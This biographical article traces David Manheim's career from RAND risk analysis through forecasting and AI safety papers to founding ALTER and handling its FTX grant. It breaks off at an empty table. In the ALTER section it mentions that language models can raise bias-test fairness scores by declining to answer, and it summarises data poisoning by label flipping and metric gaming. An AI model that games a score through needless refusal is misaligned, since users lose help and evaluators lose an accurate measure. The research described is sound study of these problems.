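# David Manheim: from policy analysis at RAND to founding ALTER in Israel

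## Risk modelling and doctoral training at RAND, 2009–2017

David Manheim is a policy researcher who works on catastrophic risks, mainly from artificial intelligence and biology. According to Foresight Institute's short online profile, *David Manheim*, he was one of the original superforecasters, the people the Good Judgment Project ranked among its most accurate forecasters. He later founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a research and policy nonprofit in Israel.

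The earliest job on Manheim's online CV (Impactio's *David Manheim*) is risk analyst at Risk Management Solutions, a company that builds catastrophe models for insurers. He worked there from 2009 to 2012, after a mathematics degree at Lander College for Men, and led the validation and review of the company's probabilistic terrorism model.

An insurer can price car insurance from past claims because accidents are common. Large terrorist attacks are too rare for that, and attackers adapt to defences, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. A probabilistic terrorism model instead uses a long list of hypothetical attacks, each pairing a target with a weapon. Modellers estimate each attack's yearly probability and the deaths and damage it would cause, and the insurer applies its own policies to these estimates to calculate its losses. For instance, an attack with a one-in-a-thousand yearly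 chance and an insured cost of $500 million adds $500,000 to the expected yearly loss. The insurer can also use the list to calculate the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. Such a model is hard to validate because there are hardly any outcomes to compare it with, so much of the work has to go into checking assumptions.

Manheim also led projects for clients, including an assessment of terrorism risk in Canada and Germany for VITA-IV, a catastrophic mortality bond. Investors in such a bond collect interest but lose some or all of their money if deaths in the covered countries rise past a set level. Other clients wanted custom models, such as one for the fires that follow an attack.

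### A doctorate inside a research organisation

In September 2012 he moved to the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit that does policy research for government agencies, foundations and companies, and enrolled at its Pardee RAND Graduate School, now the RAND School of Public Policy. RAND describes the school's doctoral programme as the only one at an independent public policy research organisation. According to LittleSis, a database of influential people, students take courses in economics and statistics while working as professional members of RAND's project teams. Doctoral candidates hold staff titles such as assistant policy researcher and are paid for the project work, which they do alongside their dissertations.

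That arrangement probably explains why his publications from these years cover such varied subjects. A Foresight Institute biography lists infectious disease, flood insurance, counter-terrorism finance and virtual currencies.

### Flood insurance after Hurricane Sandy

Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, a month after Manheim arrived at RAND. The city's Office of Long-Term Planning and Sustainability asked RAND how the flood insurance market was changing and what this would cost residents and businesses. *The Rising Cost of Flood Insurance in New York City* (Dixon, Clancy et al., 2013) summarised the answer. Manheim was the fifth of its six authors.

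Two changes planned before the storm were arriving at the same time. The Biggert-Waters Act of 2012 ended federal subsidies for some classes of building and phased out the rule that let owners keep paying their old rate after a new map moved them into a riskier zone. Meanwhile, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was replacing a flood map based on analysis from 1983. Anyone with a mortgage from a federally regulated lender must buy flood insurance if the map places the building in a high-risk area, meaning one with a 1% chance of flooding each year.

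The team compared the old map with the June 2013 draft of the new one, estimated how many buildings on each had flood insurance, and interviewed industry experts about private policies. The number of structures in high-risk areas rose from 35,700 on the old map to 67,400 on the draft, and 90% of those on the draft did not meet floodplain building standards. About 55% of the one- to four-family homes in the old zone had federal flood insurance when Sandy struck. About three-quarters of all such homes in the zone were required to have insurance, but only two-thirds of those complied. About one in five of the rest had bought it anyway. Experts estimated that 80 to 90% of very large firms had private flood insurance, compared with perhaps 5 to 10% of small ones.

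The steepest increases would fall on about 28,800 small residential buildings outside the old zone but inside the new one. An owner paying $429 a year could end up paying $5,000 to $10,000 for the same cover. About 37% of owner households in the floodplain earned less than $75,000, and a $5,000 premium would take 6.6% of income for a household earning that amount. House prices would also fall. Research elsewhere in the country had linked a $500 rise in premiums to a $10,000 fall in a property's value. At that ratio, a $5,000 rise would reduce the value by $100,000, but Dixon and colleagues did not treat the ratio as settled for New York and called for further analysis. Renters, about two-thirds of households in the new zone, would probably notice little at first, because the supply of housing is fixed in the short run.

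The team first advised reducing the risk itself, through coastal protection or by raising buildings and electrical equipment. The mayor's office estimated that 39% of buildings in the new zone would be hard to raise because they stood on narrow lots or shared walls with their neighbours. For people who could not afford the premiums, the team discussed vouchers tied to income. The objection to vouchers is that they hide the price signal that encourages owners to make their houses safer, and one proposed remedy was to combine the voucher with a loan for protective work.

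Much of the rest of the advice was to collect data. The premium estimates depended on each building's elevation, but nobody had elevations for the whole zone, so the team used scenarios it considered plausible. It also did not know the incomes of the particular households that faced the largest increases.

### Virtual currencies and armed groups

Two years later Manheim was the third of four authors on a study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, led by Joshua Baron. *National Security Implications of Virtual Currency* (Baron, O'Mahony et al., 2015) examined whether an insurgent group, a terrorist organisation or a drug cartel could issue its own virtual currency. It defined a virtual currency as a digital representation of value that people accept as payment but no central bank issues; Bitcoin was the most popular example. The study considered a group that wants people in its territory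 to use its currency for everyday buying and selling. It set aside the use of Bitcoin by such groups to launder money or raise funds, which was the main public worry at the time.

The attraction is political, because displacing the state's currency weakens the state's authority. The opportunity is greatest where the financial system is underdeveloped or damaged by conflict. A digital currency could also spread over a large area more easily than paper notes or a commodity. Adopting Bitcoin instead would bring few of these benefits and most of the same practical problems.

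Against this stood a long list of obstacles. The group would have to write secure software and find a way for people to pay with it in places where smartphones are scarce. It would have to persuade a population used to cash to trust money with no history and no physical form. And it would have to defend the system. Baron and colleagues graded the possible attackers by skill:

- Unsophisticated attackers could overload central services with traffic, or gather a majority of the computing power on which a Bitcoin-like currency depends.
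- More capable ones could exploit unknown software flaws in wallets, exchanges and phone applications.
- The most capable could corrupt the hardware or the security mechanisms underneath.

The team thought it would be difficult to design a currency that could withstand such attacks and still be usable by everyone in the group's territory. It concluded that deployment was most feasible for a group backed by a technically advanced state, and gave Iran's support for Hezbollah and Russia's for Ukrainian separatists as examples of relationships that might provide the help. No such group had yet tried, so the team based its argument on what a deployment would require. It expected the barriers to fall as groups became able to buy the necessary technology. It also thought that decentralised systems more broadly might give unskilled users online services that even a sophisticated state could not cut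 off, which could both help and harm American security.

With funding from a private foundation, Dion-Schwarz, Manheim and Johnston (2019) returned in *Terrorist Use of Cryptocurrencies* to the question the earlier team had put aside. By the time RAND published it, Manheim's post there had ended. The three reviewed the literature and interviewed current and former counter-terrorist-finance officials. They divided terrorist finance into five activities and rated how much each depends on six properties of a currency: anonymity, usability, security, acceptance, reliability and volume.

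The authors rated security critical for four of the five activities and judged existing cryptocurrencies too vulnerable to attack to provide it. For the fifth, fundraising, they rated only ease of use critical, and they saw some evidence that terrorist groups were beginning to use cryptocurrency for this purpose. They found little sign of adoption for the other activities as of 2019. They warned that this would change if a single currency combined wide acceptance with better anonymity, better security and lax regulation, and they recommended oversight and closer international cooperation between police and intelligence services.

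### Models for decisions about disease

Manheim's name comes first on one RAND report from his doctoral years, *Improving Decision Support for Infectious Disease Prevention and Control* (Manheim, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2016). Author order is the main clue to his share of the work, though only a rough one on a RAND team. The report, published on 12 July 2016, was written for both the people who build disease models and the officials who are supposed to use them. It grew out of a 2015 federal challenge to forecast dengue fever, a mosquito-borne disease that matters to the military because it is common across the tropics. Afterwards, Department of Defense leaders saw a need to connect modelling more closely to policy, and the department paid for the work with discretionary money.

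The five authors sorted models into two families. Theory-based models represent how an infection passes through a population, either in aggregate or person by person. Analysts can use them to compare interventions if they understand the disease well enough and have the data in time. Statistical models use regression or machine learning to find patterns in past data. They are better at forecasting how fast a disease will spread and when it will peak, and they do not require a full understanding of the causes. However, their forecasts go wrong when the conditions behind the old data change, and they give little help in choosing between interventions, which requires knowledge of causes.

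Manheim and colleagues thought that modelling should be done before an outbreak is under way. For decisions in the middle of one, they thought other methods were usually more valuable, such as structured questioning of experts or reviews of the ongoing response. One problem in the 2009 influenza pandemic had been that policymakers could not always work out the structure and assumptions of the models. Manheim and colleagues therefore wanted officials to state their questions, goals and options before anyone chose a model. They also wanted modellers to explain the uncertainty that comes from a simplified or mistaken model separately from the uncertainty that would remain even if the model were right, because outbreaks are partly random.

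Only one of the team's nine recommendations simply calls for better models. Most concern working relationships, such as building partnerships before an emergency, getting data to modellers on time and setting realistic expectations. The team based the recommendations on published literature and experience from recent outbreaks, and did not test them against an alternative.

### The value of information

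Manheim's dissertation was about when it is worth paying to find out more before making a decision, a general question raised by New York's missing elevation data. According to his page on RePEc Genealogy, a register of academic lineages, he received his doctorate in 2017, with Paul Davis and Kathryn Laskey as advisors.

Manheim had explained the motive a year earlier in a conference abstract, *What Do You Need to Know to Find What You Need* (2016). Policy researchers, he wrote, usually decide how much data to gather by asking what sample would give a statistically significant result, an approach statisticians reject as a direct guide to decisions. A significant result may not change what anyone does, and he proposed using decision theory to plan data collection.

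The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if the decision-maker first learns something now uncertain. The expected result is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Resources for the Future's *Value of Science 203* illustrates this with a school fundraiser that rain might ruin. In an invented example, a town faces a 30% chance of a severe flood that would cost it 100, and it can prevent the whole loss by building a barrier for 40.

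| Choice | Cost if the flood comes (30%) | Cost if it does not (70%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the barrier | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Do not build | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Learn the truth first, then choose | 40 | 0 | 12 |

Without further information, the town should not build, and its expected cost is 30. If it could learn for certain whether the flood was coming, it would build only when needed, and the expected cost would fall to 0.3 × 40 = 12. The difference, 18, is the most the town should pay for any study. In general, the value of perfect information is the expected cost of the best choice made now, minus the expected cost of making the best choice after learning the true state of the world.

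Real studies are imperfect, so they are worth less. Suppose a forecast warns of 80% of floods but also gives a false alarm 10% of the time when no flood is coming. The town will hear an alarm and build 31% of the time, which adds 12.4 to the expected cost. A flood will arrive without warning another 6% of the time, which adds 6. The total is 18.4, so this forecast is worth 11.6. Some information is worth nothing. Building pays only if the chance of a flood is above 40%, so a study that could move the estimate from 30% only as far as 20% or 35% cannot change the decision.

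The calculation becomes much harder when both the future conditions and the future decision are unclear. Public health agencies face this problem when they set up disease surveillance, since they must choose what to monitor before they know which outbreak they will face. Manheim's dissertation applied the method to disease surveillance. He used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached, and Markov chain Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many plausible values for unknown quantities when exact calculation is impractical. His 2016 poster for the Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Society, listed by Impactio, presented infectious disease as a test case for techniques he hoped to apply more broadly.

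He came away unconvinced that most people should use the quantitative tools. In a December 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What do you need to know to make a decision*, he still held that basically every question that matters calls for thinking about the value of information, but he advised readers to skip the tools and most of the dissertation. He wrote that 90% of the value would come from the six pages in which he argued that doing the basics is a better use of time than quantitative modelling.

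He suggested spending about five minutes on five basic questions. What is the decision? What important thing do you not know? Would knowing it change your choice? Is there a way to find out? Is the answer worth the cost of getting it? In the flood example, the third question matters most because it rules out the useless study before any calculation. He suggested turning to numbers only when the fifth question has no obvious answer.

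This is Manheim's own judgement, based on a handful of applications, and he made an exception for specialists. When a reader took up the dissertation anyway, Manheim replied that its third and fourth chapters were relevant only to someone designing a disease surveillance system or an early-warning system for terrorism. Two years later, he conceded in the same thread that good disease surveillance had turned out to be more important than he had implied.

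## Forecasting, pandemic research and first AI safety papers

### The Good Judgment Project

Manheim's forecasting record goes back to his years at RAND. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a tournament to find better ways of estimating the chances of world events. Competing research teams put the same questions, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date, to their own volunteers. The Good Judgment Project, a university team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

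The project ranked people by Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, for a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that then happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and one who gives 80% to something that doesn't happen scores 0.64. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster can't score well by always hedging. After each year the project named roughly the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them to work in teams.

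Some of that 2% must have been lucky, but as a group they kept their lead in later years, which luck alone would not produce. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports the project's findings that the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge than the other volunteers, were more open-minded, and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. Training in probability and working in teams also helped.

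Manheim, one of the original group, went on to forecast for Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project. Foresight Institute also lists him as a former top-100 forecaster on Metaculus, a public website that combines its users' predictions.

### The vaccine forecast

His best-known prediction concerns COVID-19 vaccines. *How David Manheim Forecasted COVID Vaccines* (2021), a Global Guessing podcast episode, credits him with an early-2020 forecast about the vaccine roll-out that was "spot on" and beat a crowd of superforecasters. The hosts' written description omits the question's wording and his estimate, so it is hard to say how far ahead of the crowd he was.

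Other forecasts from the time show how pessimistic the crowd was. On 16 March 2020, a Metaculus user named Tamay asked when at least 10 million people would have received a coronavirus vaccine, in a question titled *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus*. The question closed on 5 May. The 138 forecasters' median answer was 8 September 2021, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from March 2021 to June 2022. The true date was 30 January 2021, seven months before the median and five weeks before the start of that range. Nothing connects Manheim's forecast to this question.

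Professional forecasters were also pessimistic. In late May 2020, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020), Good Judgment Inc. put the chance of a widely available vaccine before the following April at 9%. Whether that forecast failed depends on what "widely available" meant, though 10 million people had received a vaccine two months before the deadline. In July, Fortune (2020) found that traders in prediction markets were still betting against a vaccine that year. But Manheim wasn't the only optimist. A writer for UnHerd (2020) recalled telling friends in May that regulators would probably authorise vaccines by the end of the year, and the consultancy McKinsey agreed in July.

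One correct forecast is limited evidence of exceptional skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forecaster in ten is exceptional, and that exceptional forecasters get a question this hard right 60% of the time while the others get it right 20% of the time. A correct answer then raises the chance that a given forecaster is exceptional from 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. Even 25% is generous, because the podcast picked its guest after the outcome was known, and with enough forecasters someone is almost certain to have been right. Manheim's tournament record is better evidence of his skill, since it rests on many questions that he could not choose in hindsight.

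He also published a list of his errors about the pandemic. He had pushed for better pandemic forecasting for years, yet on most platforms he did not start forecasting specific COVID-19 questions until at least mid-March 2020.

### Posts between RAND and ALTER

By early 2020 Manheim was in Israel. A draft paper from January lists his affiliation as the University of Haifa's School of Public Health. When the Macdonald-Laurier Institute published *The Philosophy of a Pandemic with Balkan Devlen and David Manheim* on 27 March, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the university's Health and Risk Communication Research Center.

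The rest of the sequence is harder to date. An undated biography, Technion's *Dr. David Manheim*, describes him as a visitor at the Technion, Israel's institute of technology in Haifa, and lists research at three other places:

- the World Bank;
- the Council on Strategic Risks, an American think tank;
- Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for the study of long-term risks that has since closed.

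The subjects ranged from COVID-19 and monitoring future pandemics to forecasting AI risks. In a second interview with Global Guessing, recorded on 29 July, probably in 2021, the hosts described Manheim's Technion post as recent and the report for the Council on Strategic Risks as new.

Both sources also describe him as lead researcher at 1Day Sooner, an organisation that speaks for volunteers in human challenge trials. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of volunteers, so they get results much faster. Critics object that doctors would be exposing healthy people to an illness they may not be able to cure. Supporters reply that informed adults can accept such a risk, and that every month saved in a pandemic protects many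 other people from the disease. In the terms of Manheim's dissertation, a challenge trial provides the same information sooner, but at a risk to the volunteers.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) was Manheim's first widely used paper on AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety nonprofit, argued that this "law" covers at least four separate mechanisms. Manheim, who had written about the law in 2016, offered to help formalise the list, which led to the short paper.

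The four categories are Garrabrant's, as the paper acknowledges. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant wrote that Manheim had helped write up the taxonomy in more detail. The paper adds subcategories and a small mathematical model for most of them. It describes a "regulator" who wants to maximise a goal G but can see only a metric M, so the regulator keeps every option for which M is above some threshold.

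**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. If a score M is true quality G plus error, choosing a high M also tends to choose a high error. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and equal variances. Half of the variation in scores then comes from quality, so a candidate who scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. In general, expected quality is the score multiplied by var(G) / (var(G) + var(error)). If the error had only a third of the variance of quality, the same candidate's expected quality would be 3. The top scorer is still the best choice in this model, but their true quality will usually be lower than their score. The same arithmetic applies to a forecaster picked for one very good year.

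**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the cause is a simplified model. For example, a straight line can fit the middle of a curve well but miss badly at the ends. In other cases the relationship itself changes past a certain point, as when wind speed varies with height in one way inside the lowest layer of the atmosphere and in another way above it. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk.

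**Causal Goodhart** requires someone to act on the system instead of only selecting from it. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the metric without teaching them anything. In a less obvious case, scores on two tests are correlated partly because both depend on test-taking skill. If the teacher drills that skill, the correlation weakens and each score becomes a poorer guide to the other. This can happen even when the regulator understands the system, just as building many windmills in one place alters the wind even if the builder knows exactly how wind behaves.

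**Adversarial Goodhart** involves other people with goals of their own. They may game a metric that is already in place, or the regulator may pay them to hit it. The second case takes its name, the cobra effect, from a story about colonial India in which the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. (The paper is careful to call the story "supposed".)

The model for gaming an existing metric is more surprising. The regulator's metric is G plus an irrelevant quantity X, and the agent selects for its own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero and is independent of the agent's goal, this selection alone doesn't help the agent, because a high product can come from two negative numbers as easily as from two positive ones. The regulator then picks options with a high metric, which tend to have a high X. Among those, the ones the agent favoured are good for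 the agent, so the regulator unknowingly helps the agent achieve its goal.

One critic, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, found the "adversarial" category too broad to be very useful and doubted that "regressional" belonged under Goodhart's name. The second complaint has some merit. Manheim himself had told Garrabrant that the adversarial kind was the only one Goodhart might have intended, and according to a footnote in the paper, its categories do not match the original discussions. They are better read as a list of ways optimising a metric goes wrong than as an interpretation of Goodhart.

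Other writers soon adopted the vocabulary. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the four variants to explain why small errors in a stated goal grow under optimisation, though Garrabrant co-wrote that paper too. A more independent example is *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), in which Thomas and Uminsky summarise the taxonomy and then discuss real cases where metrics caused harm.

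Later researchers have asked when optimisation merely stops helping and when it does harm, which the four categories leave open. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the answer depends on the tails of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call the law "weak" when pushing the metric too far is useless for the true goal and "strong" when it is harmful. The example of the candidate who scores 4 assumes normally distributed errors, which are rarely huge. If huge errors were common and huge quality was not, an extreme score would almost always be the result of error and would be almost no evidence of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work without assuming that goal and error are independent. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) mentions an experimental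 study by Karwowski and colleagues that measured how much Goodhart's law affects a particular machine learning system.

### When several systems optimise at once

The 2018 paper discussed conflict between agents briefly and noted that there was more to explore. Manheim's solo paper, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), examined how several automated systems interact when each pursues its own metric in a shared environment. It appeared in a journal in 2019.

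Its main argument is about complexity. Any learning system works with a model simpler than the world, and when the world contains other learning systems, the model has to include them too. Manheim used Texas Hold'em poker to show how fast this gets out of hand. Ignoring the betting, there are about 2.8 trillion possible situations with two players, and a third player multiplies that number roughly a thousandfold. Betting makes things worse, because each player must also work out what the others' bets reveal and which of those bets are bluffs. No system can represent all of this, so Manheim concluded that some failures are unavoidable. He sorted them into five kinds:

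| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents jointly push a system past a limit that none of them would reach alone | Two pricing programs on Amazon drove a biology book to tens of millions of dollars |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals waste resources competing | Scientists spend on grant applications the effort that could go into research |
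| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits the gaps in another's model | Traders move a price to trick others into buying or selling |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent fakes or hides the evidence another learns from | Sellers post false reviews |
| Goal co-option | One agent controls the machine or data another depends on | An attacker flips labels in the training data |

Accidental steering is the least intuitive of these because it needs no conflict. In one of the paper's models, everyone benefits as total activity rises, until it passes a threshold and everyone loses. For example, ten fishing fleets might work separate waters but share one fish population, which collapses if the total catch exceeds 100. If each fleet catches 9, the total is 90 and the stock survives. If each sees plenty of local fish and raises its catch to 11, the total is 110 and the stock collapses, even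 though no fleet did anything that looked reckless given what it could see.

Manheim thought the available remedies were weak. Designers can make a system settle for a good option instead of the best one, which reduces accidental damage but does not protect the system against others that exploit it. Human supervision was already too slow for many automated systems. He admitted that the failures so far had been "minimally disruptive" but attributed this to how rudimentary the agents of 2018 were. He therefore predicted that the trouble would grow as agents became more capable and more numerous, and that it would be harder to fix later.

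Its models are deliberately simple, and Manheim did not test them on working AI systems, so the paper does not show how common each failure would be. Researchers still cite it now that AI agents are in everyday use, for example in *Agents of Chaos* (2026).

### Fragile societies and maps of AI risk

*The fragile world hypothesis* (2020) extends the idea of harm without a culprit from software to civilisation. Manheim was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white or grey, but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim suggested that society could collapse without drawing a black ball, because as harmless technologies accumulate and depend on one another, the whole system becomes easier to break.

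A system that needs all of its parts becomes more likely to fail as the number of parts grows. If each part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ). When each part has a 1% chance of failing, that is just under 10% for ten parts and 63% for a hundred. An old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers. Every other farm in the country may need them too, so neighbours might not be able to help if they fail.

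Backups would lower these figures, so the argument depends on people not building enough of them. Manheim reasoned that a firm can lose no more than its own existence, so it has no incentive to pay for protection against the damage its failure would do to everybody else. Firms also often cannot see the danger. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Moderate spending on safety can even make matters worse, because when failures are rarer, more complexity builds up before the next one.

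The hypothesis assumes that new technology will keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, that resources will not become so abundant that resilience is cheap, and that weak points will stay hard to find. For a collapse, people must also be unable to go back to simpler methods, and failures must spread or happen at the same time. Manheim acknowledged that the hypothesis fails if any of the assumptions about fragility is false, and he did not estimate its probability. He thought the risk was probably not yet critical. Computer networks are a partial counterexample because engineers designed them to survive faults, but he replied that such designs protect only against expected faults.

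Manheim's policy advice differs from Bostrom's on preventive policing, which might stop a malicious inventor but does nothing about unintended fragility. Manheim instead wanted funders to invest in technologies that make systems more resilient, and to consider how each new technology might fail.

Manheim also worked on the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which tried to lay out the debate over catastrophic AI risk in a single diagram. Its summary report, by seven authors, appeared in 2022. The team mapped the main hypotheses and showed which conclusions depend on which disputed assumptions, so that people who disagree about the danger can find the step at which their views diverge. The software could also take probabilities for each step. The approach resembles the Bayesian networks of his dissertation, but for most of the AI questions there were no data, only experts' judgements.

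### Designing better metrics

By 2018 Manheim was also drafting a more practical sequel to the Goodhart paper, which had explained how measures fail. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) advises people who choose measures in universities, companies and government. He posted a version in January 2020, and a journal published the final one three years later.

He added a cause of failure that the earlier taxonomy had assumed away. Many organisations lack the clear goal that Goodhart's law presupposes. A school's staff, for example, may disagree about whether it matters most to produce good employees, informed citizens or happy adults. No metric can track a goal that people have not agreed on, so they first need to discuss it and compromise. He also warned against measuring whatever is easiest to count. His main example was the h-index, a score for scientists based on how often others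 cite their papers, which its inventor recommended partly because it was easy to look up.

Several of his remedies make gaming harder by keeping people uncertain. An employer can keep the metric secret, choose it after the work is done, or give random weights to its parts. These methods all sacrifice some fairness or trust, since people reasonably want to know how they will be judged. Secrets also leak. Exam questions, for example, stay secret only because teachers write new ones each year.

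Other remedies don't require secrecy. Using several measures helps, since a school rated only on reading and arithmetic gets no credit for teaching science or art. Designers can also imagine how they would cheat a metric before adopting it. Paying salespeople for reaching a fixed target instead of for every extra sale gives them less reason to steal credit or pester customers. But a fixed limit can itself become a target, as happened when regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work.

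Manheim rated each strategy by its likely effect on cost, simplicity, fairness and resistance to corruption. He based the ratings on his own judgement, backed by examples, and did not run trials to compare the strategies. He wrote that it is sometimes best not to measure at all, because the damage from bad incentives would outweigh any benefit from the metric.

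## Founding and running ALTER in Israel

In 2021, while still moving between research posts, Manheim began to set up his own organisation. His first backers came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The movement's Infrastructure Fund gave him $5,000, which covered only set-up costs such as legal fees and accounting (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, *May-August 2021*, 2021). Its Long-Term Future Fund then paid $70,000, mainly for six months of salary. Manheim had planned to work with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but the institute could not pay him, so the fund offered to pay him at the new organisation instead (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). Habryka, who handled the application, did not look at it in great depth because the institute would have been happy to pay for the same work.

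The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) incorporated as an Israeli nonprofit in March 2022. According to eJewishPhilanthropy's *How FTX’s implosion is costing Israel’s effective altruism movement*, it was one of two organisations that grew out of Effective Altruism Israel, along with Probably Good, which gives career advice. In June ALTER announced that it would build up academic and policy work in Israel on preventing catastrophic and existential risks, meaning disasters that could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity.

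Most of what is known about ALTER's work since then comes from updates that Manheim posts on the Effective Altruism Forum about every six months. He is fairly open about failures in them, but his readers include potential funders, and few outsiders have written about ALTER. Several of the grants he reports also appear on the funders' own lists.

The staff has always been small. Naham Shapiro joined as operations manager in 2022 and took over much of the daily running. Manheim directed ALTER from the start and became its full-time director of research and policy in 2023. ALTER reported that by the end of that year its board had eight members: Yonatan Cale, Shahar Avin, Vanessa Kosoy, Joshua Fox, Edo Arad, Gidi Kadosh, Daniel Aronovich and Ezra Hausdorff. Hausdorff was also chief executive of Effective Altruism Israel, and Kosoy led a mathematical research programme that ALTER helped fund.

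### A conference, fellowships and a prize

ALTER's first large project was a conference at the Technion in autumn 2022, intended to interest Israeli academics and graduate students in AI safety. The Technion's *AI Safety Israel Conference* (2022) lists two organisers, Manheim and Erez Firt, the academic director of a centre for humanities and AI that the Technion shares with the University of Haifa. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. ALTER considered the event a success because it raised the subject's profile and identified possible collaborators, but gave no attendance figures.

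Ram Rachum became ALTER's first AI safety fellow. He studied how several AI agents cooperate or deceive one another, a subject close to that of Manheim's 2018 paper on multiparty failures. During the fellowship he helped run a London conference on rebellion and disobedience in AI and wrote several papers, including one accepted by an international conference on multi-agent systems for 2024. By the end of 2023 the fellowship was over and Rachum was looking for other support. Rona Tobolsky, a policy fellow, worked on biological risk and salt iodization that same year. In 2024 Asher Brass of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy agreed to serve as a fellow on standards alongside his existing job.

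Choosing whom to support was harder than finding candidates. Some research presented as safety work also makes AI systems more capable, and the net effect can be hard to foresee. Manheim screened proposals himself but admitted he had limited ability to judge the less obvious cases. He relied on informal advice from researchers elsewhere and on mentors who knew the technical field better, and called this a bottleneck.

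ALTER also tried cheaper ways to build a local community. It helped start an introductory course on AI safety, encouraged weekly co-working days at Effective Altruism Israel's office, and hosted a closed question-and-answer session for 20 people with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The war that began in October 2023 interrupted the co-working days, and a year later the organisers were still discussing whether to restart them.

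In the second half of 2025, ALTER and the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence announced an annual prize for AI safety research done in Israel. Entries were due by 31 December. Three academic advisers, Reuth Mirsky, Sarah Keren and Scott Aaronson, were to do the final review. ALTER said in its mid-2026 update that the judging was over and the winner would be announced at an Israeli AI conference.

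Technion's *Congratulations to Rom Himelstein and Amit Levi* (2026), dated 21 June, reports that the two graduate students received an honourable mention in the "Israeli National AI Safety Research Award". This is probably ALTER's award, since the title and timing fit, but the notice doesn't mention ALTER. Their paper deals with a flaw in tests of social bias, which often ask a language model a loaded multiple-choice question and count "cannot be determined" as a fair answer. When Himelstein and Levi got models to answer instead of declining, they found many stereotypes that the usual score had missed. The flaw is an example of the problem in Manheim's Goodhart paper, since a model can improve its fairness score by refusing more often.

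### The FTX money

When ALTER began, the FTX Future Fund, a charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had agreed to pay for most of its operations, policy work and conferences for 18 months, and had made a separate grant to hire a mathematician. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) also listed $400,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for general support. In June 2022 Manheim expected these funds to last through 2024 and perhaps longer, but ALTER could not keep all of the money.

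FTX collapsed that November with an $8 billion shortfall, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was soon arrested for fraud. ALTER already had the grant in its account. Manheim told eJewishPhilanthropy that he was treating the grant as lost and would not spend money that might otherwise "compensate people who were defrauded". He said he was furious about FTX's ethics and its lack of basic financial controls, and about the possibility that Bankman-Fried had used effective altruism as a cover story. He said ALTER would survive but had stopped work on several projects.

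Accounts of the grant differ on its size and purpose. eJewishPhilanthropy put it at about one million shekels, or $288,000, roughly ALTER's annual budget, while EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, an entry that Manheim last edited in May 2024, lists $320,000. Exchange rates may explain the gap. The shekel lost value during 2022, so $320,000 received in the spring would have been about a million shekels, which was worth only $288,000 by December. eJewishPhilanthropy described a grant to get more iodized salt to Israelis, but Manheim's announcement from before the collapse describes general funding, which could have included the salt project.

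In January 2023 ALTER reported that its bank had barred it from accepting payments from international organisations because it had received FTX funds. It therefore could not collect grants it had already won, and it considered borrowing from Effective Altruism Israel. Even once those grants arrived, they would now last only until the end of 2023. Manheim kept the FTX money in a separate account while lawyers worked out who owned it. The banking problems were largely over by June.

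By December 2023 ALTER had settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate and returned everything it had not spent. It had spent or committed about a third of the original grant before the bankruptcy. If the $320,000 figure is right, ALTER used roughly $107,000 and returned roughly $213,000.

| Year | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
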